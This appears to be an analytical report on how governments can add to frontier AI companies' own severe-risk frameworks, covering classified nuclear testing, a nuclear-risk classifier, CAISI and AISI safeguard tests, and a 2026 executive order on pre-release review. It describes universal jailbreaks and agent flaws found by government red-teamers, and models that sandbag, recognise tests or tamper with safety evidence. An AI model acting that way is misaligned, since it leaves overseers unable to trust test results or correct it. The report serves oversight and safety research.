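# What governments can add to AI companies' own management of severe risks

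## What AI companies do about severe risks, and what they lack

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models can write software, explain laboratory methods and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Only a few companies build them. Three of these, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States, each run their own programme for assessing and limiting the worst harm their models could do. Public bodies have begun to work alongside these programmes. What these bodies can usefully add depends on how the programmes work and where they fall short.

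OpenAI's plan for managing these risks, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), defines "severe harm" as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Companies worry about three main routes to such harm. A model might help people make a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon that they could not have made on their own. It might find and exploit software flaws well enough to let a small group attack military or industrial systems. Or people might lose control of an AI system whose training gave it aims its developers never intended. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a case where loss of control begins inside an AI company, because a model that staff rely on heavily could tamper with the training of its successors and with the evidence about its own safety.

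### How a company risk framework works

A company risk framework is a developer's published plan for testing its models for severe risks and responding at set levels of danger. Under most of these plans, if a model has a certain dangerous capability, the company must have certain protections in place before it continues. OpenAI's framework, which is among the most detailed, dates from April 2025. The company still works under it but announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that a revision would follow.

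OpenAI first decides which capabilities to watch. It tracks a capability closely if staff can trace a plausible path from it to severe harm and can measure how close a model has come. The harm must also be immediate or irreversible, and nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools of 2021. Three areas meet these conditions: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (using AI to speed up AI research). OpenAI includes self-improvement because new dangers could then appear faster than its staff can find and contain them. It puts other capabilities on a research list because it cannot yet measure them well or because they do harm only indirectly. One is "sandbagging", where a model performs worse in a safety test than it would in real use.

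For each tracked area OpenAI then sets two risk thresholds, High and Critical.

| Area | High: the model can | Critical: the model can |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | give a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known threat | enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or make a biological threat from start to finish without a human |
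| Cybersecurity | run whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and use of important software flaws | find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without a human, or devise and execute new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | help as much as a strong mid-career research engineer assigned to every OpenAI researcher in 2024 | automate AI research fully, for example by cutting the time for a new generation of models to a fifth of what it was in 2024, for months on end |

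A model rated High needs security controls during development and adequate safeguards before release. A model rated Critical needs adequate safeguards during development as well. OpenAI had not worked out what the development safeguards would be when it wrote the framework, so it committed to halting further development of any Critical model until it had. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI rated a model Critical for the first time, because of its hacking ability.

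OpenAI then tests what a determined attacker could get from the model. Its testers use a version that, unlike the one ordinary users get, almost never refuses dangerous requests. They run it at its strongest settings and connect it to the best software tools available. Every model the framework covers goes through automated tests, with the scores that count as a warning sign set in advance. For biological weapons, the questions cover an attacker's work from the first idea to the release of the agent, including how to fix laboratory procedures that go wrong. If the results leave doubt, the company can add slower studies, such as laboratory experiments or attempts by human experts to get dangerous help from the model. OpenAI treats any single round of tests as a lower bound on what the model can do, since somebody may later find a better way to use it.

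The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI's own leaders, which judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. Test scores inform that judgement but don't decide it. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff list the ways the harm could happen and match each with a safeguard and a way to measure how well it works. They can guard against malicious users by training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring accounts for signs of misuse, or restricting access to people they trust. If the risk is that the model itself misbehaves, they need evidence that it cannot act alone for long, that human and automated overseers would catch it, or that it lacks the permissions to do damage.

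The advisory group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards too weak. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the process. Outside experts may test the model or comment on the evidence, but only if OpenAI decides that the case warrants it. The company that wants to sell the model therefore employs the people who judge whether it is safe enough. They must judge whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but the framework gives no figure or standard of proof for "sufficiently". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, mainly objects that without a stated level of assurance, the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

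### The Seoul commitments and their limits

Companies began writing such plans without any government telling them to. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December. In 2024, leading AI companies made the practice an international promise by signing the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. According to a July 2025 blog post by Kendrea Beers for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), they promised to manage risks effectively, to hold themselves accountable for developing and releasing their systems safely, and to be open with outsiders, including governments. OpenAI (2025) published an account of its own progress before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

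Safety frameworks have spread among AI companies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, compares twelve of them. All twelve describe some form of accountability and some procedure for updating the policy. Eight give conditions under which the company would halt development, and seven commit to drawing out a model's full abilities when testing it. These counts cover only what companies wrote down, and a weak clause counts the same as a strong one.

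It is harder to establish whether companies keep to their plans. The best evidence comes from Anthropic, which reviewed its first year under its plan and published the lapses it found. According to its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026), staff finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from the model. The company judged that none of this had made its models noticeably less safe, which seems fair for a three-day delay. But outsiders know about the lapses only because Anthropic chose to report them, and part of its remedy was to lengthen the required interval between tests from three months to six.

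Companies can also rewrite their plans at any time. Anthropic's policy went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. In May 2025 the company narrowed one of its security standards by excluding more kinds of corrupt or compromised employees from the attackers it had to withstand. Other revisions made the policy stricter. Since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold Anthropic to its public mission, has had the power to approve the outside reviewers of the company's risk reports. Frequent revision is sensible when the technology changes this fast, but it means that a promise may be gone by the time it becomes hard to keep.

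### The case for a government contribution

In her CSET post, Beers argues that the US government should build on the frameworks rather than replace them, since comprehensive legislation might be years away. She wants the government to add security expertise, transparency and best practice, which she says it is better placed to supply than any company. She calls the measures relatively light-touch and thinks agencies could carry out many of them with their existing powers and money. Her proposals and the later practice in the United States and Europe involve the following public bodies.

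- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the AI testing unit of the US Commerce Department and bore the name US AI Safety Institute until June 2025.
- The National Security Agency (NSA) gathers signals intelligence and protects classified systems.
- The Department of Homeland Security prepares for national emergencies and coordinates the protection of critical infrastructure.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which belongs to Homeland Security, helps civilian agencies and private operators defend their networks.
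- The Department of Energy runs the national laboratories and, through its National Nuclear Security Administration, maintains the country's nuclear weapons.
- The Bureau of Industry and Security, also in the Commerce Department, administers export controls.
- The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models for the British government.
- The AI Office of the European Commission supervises the European Union's rules for general-purpose models.

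The companies agree with her about security expertise. OpenAI writes in its framework that it put nuclear weapons on its research list partly because nobody can fully study their development outside a classified setting. A tester without clearance cannot tell whether a model's answer about warhead design is a dangerous insight or a plausible mistake. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association that then had six member companies, told the White House that the government has expertise and intelligence on weapons of mass destruction that exist nowhere else, and asked for voluntary government tests before and after release. An industry group has its own reasons to want friendly relations with the government, but the law does keep this knowledge from companies, however much they spend on research.

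AI companies also lack some of the intelligence that governments have about attackers. Beers argues that Chinese state hackers could steal a trained model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, and that a company defending itself against a foreign intelligence service would do better with help from the NSA. Agencies cannot share everything, because some reports would reveal how they got the information, but they can at least share what they have learned from running their own secure facilities. Companies would help the agencies too, since they see attacks that the agencies do not.

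Transparency is meant to give the government information it lacks. Beers notes that the government funded or carried out the work on many earlier technologies of military importance, so it knew what existed. Frontier AI, however, was developed in private firms. Officials need to know how a company intends its models to behave, how closely the models match that intent, what they are capable of, and how the company is preparing for the dangers. A company has ordinary commercial reasons to withhold some of this, because describing a new capability helps rivals and reporting harm damages its reputation.

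Beers wants companies to publish the documents that define how their models should behave, along with enough test evidence for outside experts to judge whether a company is following its own framework. She also wants them to tell the public who has access to the most powerful capabilities. She points out that OpenAI and Anthropic already publish their behaviour documents, so this kind of disclosure is evidently compatible with running a business. More sensitive facts could go to a body such as CAISI, though she is openly torn about how much to keep secret. Some secrecy about new capabilities would give officials time to respond, but too much would breed mistrust at home and abroad. She also wants legal protection for independent researchers and for employees who speak up, because ordinary whistleblower law covers illegal acts, and much dangerous conduct in AI is legal.

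Her view is less purely voluntary than the label "light-touch" suggests, since she accepts that Congress may have to act if companies do not disclose these things themselves. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, is more doubtful that companies will volunteer enough. Its *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025) predicts that voluntary sharing will probably be insufficient as companies have more to lose from openness, and recommends that officials prepare a plan for compulsory sharing and testing in case that happens.

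Best practice is the part of Beers's programme that faces the problem of competition. If one company holds back a model for three months to build better safeguards while a rival releases an equally capable model with weak ones, the careful company loses customers and the public gains little, because anyone bent on harm can use the rival's model. Anthropic calls this a "collective action problem" and rewrote its policy in February 2026 because of it. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the company had earlier promised to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of danger. Anthropic now keeps one list of protections it plans whatever others do and another of protections the whole industry should adopt, and it declines to promise to follow the second list on its own. It wrote that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, so it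 changed the policy based on a forecast.

OpenAI's and Google's plans also take their rivals' safeguards into account. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protections, provided that OpenAI announces the change, does not meaningfully add to the overall risk and stays more protective than the rival. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lets the company count weak protections on other public models as a reason to think its own release adds little danger. Each clause makes sense for a single firm, but if every firm reasons this way, the least careful firm will strongly influence how careful the others are.

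Beers proposes that CAISI bring together experts from industry, government and universities to agree on good practice for each of five components of a framework, including what to do when a competitor has already crossed a threshold. Companies would then have less research to do and would know what officials expect. Such a standard would help a firm that does not know what adequate protection looks like much more than one that knows but fears the cost, because a voluntary standard does not lower that cost. Beers suggests the standard might still gain some force if judges used it to decide whether a company had taken reasonable care.

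### Two rival views

One alternative is to leave severe risks to companies and markets. The people who understand frontier models mostly work for the companies, as CNAS concedes, and a company can revise its safety plan in weeks. Companies also have reason to avoid a disaster because it could damage their reputations and expose them to lawsuits. Any rule written now would rest largely on projections about dangers that may take another form, and it might slow useful work in medicine or defence. Vice President JD Vance drew on this reasoning in Paris in February 2025, when he warned that too restrictive an approach would mean "paralyzing one of the most promising technologies" in generations. His objection to heavy regulation doesn't imply that government has nothing to offer, and the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave federal agencies many tasks.

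Market incentives alone don't make a company account for all the harm its models could cause. If a model helps to cause thousands of deaths, most of the victims will be neither customers nor shareholders, so a company that weighs only its own losses will spend too little on prevention. Companies also can't buy classified information on the market.

The opposite view is that only binding regulation will work. A company can rewrite a voluntary plan when it becomes expensive, and the developers that most need restraint are the least likely to volunteer for it. A rule that applies to everyone removes the careless firm's advantage, which a best-practice document cannot do. Some companies now say something close to this. Anthropic thinks the best way to put its industry-wide recommendations into effect is probably for third parties, perhaps under national law, to decide which developers must argue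 that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to require developers to secure their systems. But established firms may find such rules easier to comply with than newcomers would, so their support is weaker evidence for the rules than it looks.

The choice between voluntary and binding measures has become less stark since Beers wrote. GovAI observes that lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have based legal duties on the companies' frameworks. OpenAI (2026) has published a separate document on how its practices fit the Californian and European requirements. At the US federal level, Executive Order 14409 has introduced a classified threshold of hacking ability that identifies models for special attention.

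Governments would still need the things Beers asks for if they made rules binding. A regulator deciding whether a model is safe enough needs people who understand weapons, access to what the company knows, and some agreed idea of what good protection is. Trying out a practice before making it compulsory can also show whether companies can comply. Beers gives the example that a law might require a level of resistance to "jailbreaks" (tricks that get a model to ignore its safety training) that turns out to be infeasible.

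## Government testing of models with classified knowledge

An AI company cannot fully judge on its own whether its model could help someone build a nuclear weapon, because US law restricts the necessary knowledge to people the government has cleared. According to the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data*, a page of legal definitions, the protected category covers all information on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. It excludes only information the government has declassified or removed from the category.

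Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, nuclear weapons information is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a student working alone. Lawyers call it "born secret" because, unlike most secret information, it doesn't need an official to classify it. *AI “Born Secret”?*, by Zhang and Henderson, uses two cases from the 1970s to examine what this rule means for AI models. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed an atomic bomb on paper from public information, and the government classified his work. In 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* planned to print an article by Howard Morland explaining how to build a hydrogen bomb, which he had pieced together from interviews and public sources. The government argued that the danger lay in combining the information, and a judge granted a preliminary order against publication.

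A frontier model has learned from far more public physics than either man did, and it too can combine the pieces. If a model produced instructions for a bomb, Zhang and Henderson see a high chance that a court would treat the answer as a communication of Restricted Data, although the 1979 ruling does not bind other courts. If a company tested on its own and its model gave a correct answer, its staff would not know the answer was correct, and the company would be storing a secret it has no right to keep.

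The case for government testing is narrower for chemical and biological weapons, because much of the dangerous knowledge is in the open scientific literature and a company can hire virologists. In her CSET post, Beers nevertheless wants CAISI and the national laboratories to keep using classified datasets to measure these risks. This work builds on a 2024 memorandum between the Commerce and Energy departments. Such data could include what intelligence agencies know about the steps where real weapons programmes stalled.

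### How a government test runs

CAISI, part of the Commerce Department's measurement agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests companies' models under voluntary agreements. It signed the first two in August 2024, with Anthropic and OpenAI, when it was the US AI Safety Institute. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company would give the institute access to major new models before and after release. The institute and the companies would also do joint research on measuring and reducing risks, and the institute would suggest safety improvements in consultation with its British counterpart. The announcement mentions no power to stop a release.

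The company then provides the model, often with its safeguards reduced or removed, as in OpenAI's own tests. Otherwise the model would refuse most of the testers' requests, and they would learn little about what it could explain to someone who got past the safeguards. When the testers are also evaluating the safeguards, the company supplies several versions, from unprotected to fully protected, so they can see how much each layer blocks.

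Specialists have to use a classified system to test a model with classified nuclear questions. They cannot type the questions into a company's website, because the questions alone would reveal what the government knows. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that Anthropic and the Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) began running Claude, Anthropic's model, in a top secret computing environment in April 2024, with help from the company's existing partnership with Amazon's cloud business. Anthropic believed this was the first time a frontier model had run in such an environment.

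Inside, NNSA staff "red-teamed" the model, or tried to make it fail, by questioning it to see whether someone could use it to develop a weapon. They began with Claude 3 Sonnet and later moved to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024. The pilot was due to run until February 2025.

The last step, reporting the results to the company, is the hardest because a full report could reveal secrets. Telling engineers that an answer is dangerous also confirms that it is correct. The agency can instead send a general judgement, or advice written at a lower level of classification. Anthropic has not disclosed what NNSA found, so the public does not know how much those models could have helped a bomb-maker.

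### The nuclear-risk filter

One public product of this testing is a classifier, a program that labels conversations on nuclear subjects as worrying or harmless. NNSA and the national laboratories helped Anthropic build it after a year of questioning Claude.

NNSA began by listing signs that distinguish conversations about weapons development from those about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It kept the list at a classification level that allowed it to share the list with Anthropic's staff, who turned it into a filter. They needed examples to test the filter, but NNSA could not release its secrets and Anthropic did not want to hand over its users' conversations. Anthropic therefore took sample prompts from NNSA and generated hundreds of artificial ones, some alarming and some innocent. It ran these through the filter and sent the results to NNSA, whose experts checked the labels. Anthropic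 then adjusted the filter, and the two sides repeated the process.

FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that the filter was tested on more than 300 artificial prompts. It caught 94.8% of the prompts about weapons, raised no false alarms, and labeled 96.2% of all the prompts correctly.

Those rates imply that only about 80 of the test's roughly 300 prompts were innocent. The filter's only mistakes were the 5.2% of harmful prompts it missed, and mistakes made up 3.8% of the whole test. If *h* is the harmful share of the prompts, then 0.052 × *h* = 0.038, so *h* is about 0.73, or about 220 prompts. Flagging none of 80 innocent prompts is weak evidence that the filter rarely raises false alarms. A filter that wrongly flagged 3.7% of innocent conversations would still have about a one in twenty chance of flagging none of the 80. Anthropic also does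 not say whether it kept back fresh prompts for the final score. If it tested the filter on the same prompts it had used to adjust it, the score overstates how well the filter would do on new ones.

A false-alarm rate of a few per cent would matter a great deal, because hardly anyone asks a chatbot for help with a nuclear weapon. Suppose ten conversations in a million are dangerous (an invented figure, since Anthropic has published none). At the detection rate in the test, the filter would catch nine or ten of them. With a false-alarm rate of a few per cent, it would also flag tens of thousands of harmless conversations.

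| False-alarm rate | Innocent conversations flagged per million | Flags that point to real danger |
|---|---|---|
| 3.7% | about 37,000 | about 1 in 3,900 |
| 1% | about 10,000 | about 1 in 1,060 |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | about 1 in 106 |
| 0.001% | about 10 | about 1 in 2 |

Even at a false-alarm rate of 1%, a reviewer who spent five minutes on each flag would need more than 800 hours to find those nine or ten conversations. If the filter blocked users, it would turn away about a thousand students, engineers and newspaper readers for each person it was meant to stop. To show that a filter had reached the rate in the bottom row, testers would have to run about 300,000 harmless prompts through it without a false alarm.

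When Anthropic ran the filter on a portion of Claude's traffic, it wrongly flagged people who were discussing nuclear weapons because of events in the Middle East. A second program, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly classified these as talk about the news. Anthropic uses a similar two-stage design in newer filters against other kinds of misuse. A first filter that uses little computing power screens everything, and a slower, more accurate one checks only what the first flags. If the second stage cleared 99% of the false alarms in the 1% row, about 100 would remain. The second stage adds little, however, if both stages misclassify the same kind of conversation.

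Anthropic also reports that the filter caught prompts from its own red team, whose members did not know it was running. This is better evidence than the artificial test, because the team did not write those prompts to test the filter. But the prompts were deliberately alarming, and the company does not say how many there were or how many the filter missed.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a specialist in nuclear safety, doubts that the filter protects anyone. *Anthropic Has a Plan* (Gault, 2025) reports that she called the company's promise security theatre. She argues that a filter has nothing to hold back if Claude's training data never contained nuclear secrets. The cases of Phillips and Morland count against this, because neither man had secret information and both produced work that the government wanted to suppress. Her doubts about the evidence are better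 founded. The published test measures how well the filter agrees with NNSA's labels, and outsiders cannot tell how useful the blocked answers would have been to a bomb-maker. A bomb also needs plutonium or enriched uranium. Phillips made his design to argue for tighter control of plutonium, and Zhang and Henderson wonder whether governments should now rely more on controlling such materials than on restricting information.

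The filter takes comparatively few resources. Anthropic promised to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, and an Anthropic spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily put it in place.

### What government testers found in company safeguards

The most detailed public evidence on government testing comes from 2025, when CAISI and its British counterpart, AISI, attacked the safeguards of both companies. The companies published accounts of these tests, which, as they describe them, used no classified material.

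OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) covers two projects. In the first, CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer and visits websites for its user. CAISI used early access to learn how the system was built, and later attacked the released version. It found two previously unknown security flaws. In certain circumstances, a skilled attacker could have used them to take control of the computers the agent was using in a session and act as the user on any website where that person had logged in. CAISI at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because other protections would block an attack. Its specialists in conventional software security and in AI then worked out an attack that succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of hearing about it.

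In the second project, AISI tried to get forbidden biological help from ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. It looked for universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that defeat the safeguards for many requests. The work ran from May 2025 until after GPT-5 came out in August, with meetings about once a week. OpenAI gave the testers prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with some protections removed, its internal policy on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the AI programs that monitor conversations. It also switched off the system that would normally have banned the testers' accounts.

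AISI sent back more than a dozen detailed reports. In response, OpenAI changed its product settings, corrected how it enforced its rules, and retrained some of its filters. By the end, AISI judged the safeguards substantially stronger. Getting past all of them now required advanced techniques, and anyone developing such an attack would have set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned their account before they finished.

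Anthropic let both institutes test several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, its filters against jailbreaks. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), they found several kinds of weakness, some before release and some after. The company dealt with most of these through patches and better detection. One universal jailbreak pointed to a fault in the basic design, so Anthropic restructured its safeguards against the whole class of attacks. The testers also wrote software that improves an attack automatically, which produced another universal jailbreak that the company was still learning from in September 2025. They also questioned the company's reasoning, including how much evidence its claims needed and how fast it could respond to a new attack.

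Nearly all of this account comes from the companies, which chose what to disclose and had an incentive to describe problems they had already fixed. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) mostly refers readers to the companies' posts, and CAISI has since halted its publications. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* also leaves the companies to report the findings, but it confirms that they gave AISI tools and details that were not public. Some of OpenAI's account is still believable because it reflects badly on the company, and few companies would invent an attack on their own product that worked half the time.

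The AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart. For certain kinds of malicious request, AISI's experts needed 40 times as much effort to break the better protected one. Companies can therefore make attacks much harder, but AISI has found weaknesses in every system it has tested. Testers' findings can also help protect later models. OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra describes checking the model against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing, which catches old weaknesses that new training might have brought back.

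### The agreements of May 2026 and the TRAINS Taskforce

On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with three more developers: Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says the agreements cover testing before and after release, allow testing in classified environments, and build on earlier partnerships that CAISI had renegotiated to fit the Trump administration's priorities. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models.

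It is hard to judge the value of the work from that number, because NIST does not break it down by subject or length, or say how many evaluations led a company to change anything. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026), an article in the security trade press, argues that CAISI's credibility will depend on whether its assessments change what companies release and how. The companies' accounts suggest that the 2025 safeguard tests met that standard, but there is no public evidence on whether most of the other evaluations did.

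CAISI's staff know how to test models, but knowledge of weapons is spread across many agencies. To combine this expertise, the government set up the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), chaired by CAISI, in November 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members as the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency. The NSA, CISA and ten national laboratories joined through their parent departments.

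By May 2026, people from more than ten agencies were taking part in the taskforce. They develop new tests, assess risks together and carry out joint red-teaming. Their remit covers nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, critical infrastructure and conventional military uses. Companies deal mainly with CAISI, which negotiates access. Evaluators from other agencies can join a test and give feedback through the taskforce.

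A company that deals with several agencies separately can lose its partnership with one of them for reasons unrelated to safety. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop working with the company's technology. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) quotes an NNSA spokesperson as saying that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic. A dispute over military use had thus put the most advanced partnership for testing models for nuclear risks in doubt. Anthropic's partnership with CAISI held up better, since SecureWorld listed the company in May among those with a renegotiated agreement.

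### Did the tests need a government?

Tests of what a model knows about nuclear weapons need government involvement, because by law only people with clearance can ask the questions and judge the answers. The argument is much weaker for the safeguard tests, because none of the flaws that the companies describe took secret knowledge to find. The testers needed skill, time and unusual access, and OpenAI says that this access let AISI find some failures that would have been much harder for a real attacker to find. An independent evaluator (an organisation outside both company and government) might have found the same flaws with the same access.

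Companies also use private testers. OpenAI put its biological safeguards through more than 5,000 hours of testing in three campaigns and brought in outside partners besides AISI. METR's outside tests supported Anthropic's judgment that its Mythos 5 model was still well below Anthropic's own engineers at AI research. The 2025 work shows that government teams found flaws that remained after the companies' own testing, but not whether those teams are better than private testers. To learn that, a company would have to give both the same model, access and time and compare what they found. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has described such a comparison.

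Government testing has other advantages. A company may be more willing to give a model without safeguards, and a list of its known weaknesses, to an agency that routinely guards secrets and sells no competing product. Officials also learn from doing the tests themselves. The AI Security Institute gives this as one of its two purposes, alongside helping developers, and a private evaluator's report to its client would not serve it. OpenAI argues that the federal government should lead the testing of the most advanced systems because no American state could fully match its expertise, resources and access. That is probably true of weapons knowledge, but OpenAI makes the argument as part of its case for a single national set of rules, and a company that operates in every state has an obvious interest in such rules.

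Classified knowledge could soon matter more for chemical and biological risks. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 could help with known weapons but fell short of its threshold for new ones. It called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. A company can test how much a model helps novices by recruiting some and watching how far they get with it. Testing how much it would help a well-funded group with its own scientists requires knowing what such groups can already do without AI, and intelligence agencies are better placed than any company to know that.

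Government testing overlaps more with private testing in cybersecurity. In July 2026, Anthropic reported AISI's tests of Claude Opus 5 on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks, alongside five tests of its own. The results placed the model above Opus 4.8 and below Mythos 5. That ranking is more credible because a team with no stake in selling the model also ran tests, but a good private laboratory can build simulated networks too.

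### Short access and models that recognise a test

The best findings took a long time. CAISI found the flaws in ChatGPT Agent while attacking the released version, even though it had seen the product early. AISI worked on OpenAI's biological safeguards for more than three months. Anthropic kept in daily contact with government testers at critical moments, and says that sustained work uncovers more complex weaknesses than a single evaluation can. The 30-day federal review before release is much shorter than AISI's project. The White House finalised the rules for federal testing in August 2026 but has not published them, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. There is also now a dispute over AISI's early access to American models.

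When testing time is short, finding nothing dangerous is weak evidence that a model is safe. A tester who finds nothing in a month may only have run out of time, and a slow study such as a laboratory experiment may not fit into a month at all. A dangerous answer, though, is definite evidence even if it comes in the first week. Testing after release partly makes up for the lack of time when the company runs the model on its own computers and can fix a flaw in a day. It helps little if anyone can download the model's weights, because nobody can recall those copies.

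A longer test does not help if the model behaves differently when it is being tested. Models can sometimes recognize a test from signs such as an overly tidy scenario or a question no ordinary user would ask. A model might then act more carefully than it would in normal use, or "sandbag" by performing worse than it can. Classified tests contain many such signs, including an isolated network and questions about warheads from one expert after another.

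How much it matters that a model can recognise a test depends on what the test is for. The nuclear-risk filter is a separate program that labels text, so its detection rate does not change if Claude recognises a test. Tests of weapons knowledge are more vulnerable because a model could hide what it knows. Specialists can ask the same question in many forms and look for implausible gaps, such as a model solving a hard problem but failing an easier one in the same field. A model that held back consistently could still mislead them. The problem is worst in tests for loss of control, which are meant to show what a model does when it has a chance to escape oversight. If the model recognises that the chance is staged, its behaviour does not show what it would do with a real one.

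Testers can read a model's written reasoning for signs that it has recognised a test, although the model may not write down everything that affects its answer. They can also compare its behaviour in tests with its behaviour in ordinary work, using records that the company holds. OpenAI, for example, lists monitoring of GPT-6 Astra's full runs, including its written reasoning, among its safety measures. A government team with a copy of the model on a secret network sees only its own questions and the model's answers. Users' privacy would be an obstacle to getting records of ordinary use from the company, as it was when Anthropic and NNSA tested their filter on artificial prompts instead.

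## Government review before release and control over early access

CAISI's testing agreements let officials examine a model, but the company still decides when to release it and to whom. In June 2026 the Trump administration began to influence both decisions. On 2 June the president signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary review of models with strong hacking abilities. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export-control law to bar foreigners from accessing two of Anthropic's models, and Anthropic withdrew them worldwide.

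### What the order provides

Section 3 of the order (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026) gave the Treasury, the Defense Department (through the NSA), and Homeland Security (through CISA) 60 days to set up the review.

Officials begin with a classified benchmark that tests how well a model can hack. They use it to set a threshold, and a model that exceeds that threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director makes that decision after consulting the National Cyber Director (the president's cybersecurity adviser), the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and other defence officials, so the NSA both helps to set the standard and applies it. Officials share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate". Ropes & Gray, a law firm, points out that a company may therefore not know in advance whether its model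 will count. The benchmark measures only hacking, so a model that could help someone design a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the review.

A company that takes part can ask the government whether a model it is still developing is covered. If it is, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days, on agreed terms for confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. It could also offer less time, such as a week. Under the order, the 30 days come before the company gives the model to "other trusted partners", the organisations that get to use it ahead of everyone else. Some press accounts instead describe the period as 30 days before public release. The order doesn't limit how long the trusted partners may have the model to themselves, so the public could wait much longer than a month.

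The company and the government choose the trusted partners together. Early access is meant to let defenders use a model that is good at finding software flaws to repair their own systems before attackers can use it. Another part of the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as possible users. Early access also has commercial value, because a security firm chosen as a partner can offer its customers something its rivals can't, and Ropes & Gray warns of a tiered market. The order gives no criteria for choosing partners beyond secure innovation and the protection of critical infrastructure.

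It also does not specify what happens if the agencies find something alarming. They gain no power to delay the release, and the company gains no procedure for disputing their findings. Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But that clause limits only section 3, and section 5 preserves every power that agencies hold under other laws, including export controls.

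An earlier draft offered the government up to 90 days of access, according to PPC Land (2026), a trade news site. It already contained the NSA director's decision, the joint choice of partners and the clause against licensing, so the main change to the review was to cut the window by two thirds. Trump dropped the draft on 21 May, hours before he was due to sign it. He said publicly that he disliked "certain aspects" and feared for America's lead over China. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports, citing one unnamed source, that his former AI adviser David Sacks secured the shorter window and kept the scheme voluntary while others pushed to make it compulsory. PPC Land also mentions a worry that the 90 days might stop companies from sharing models with allied governments for testing. A dispute over such sharing arose in September despite the shorter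 window.

### The directive of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was meant for members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive security work. About 200 firms had access to Mythos through the programme that month, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026).

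Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. According to the administration's account in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Amazon raised the problem and Anthropic failed to respond seriously.

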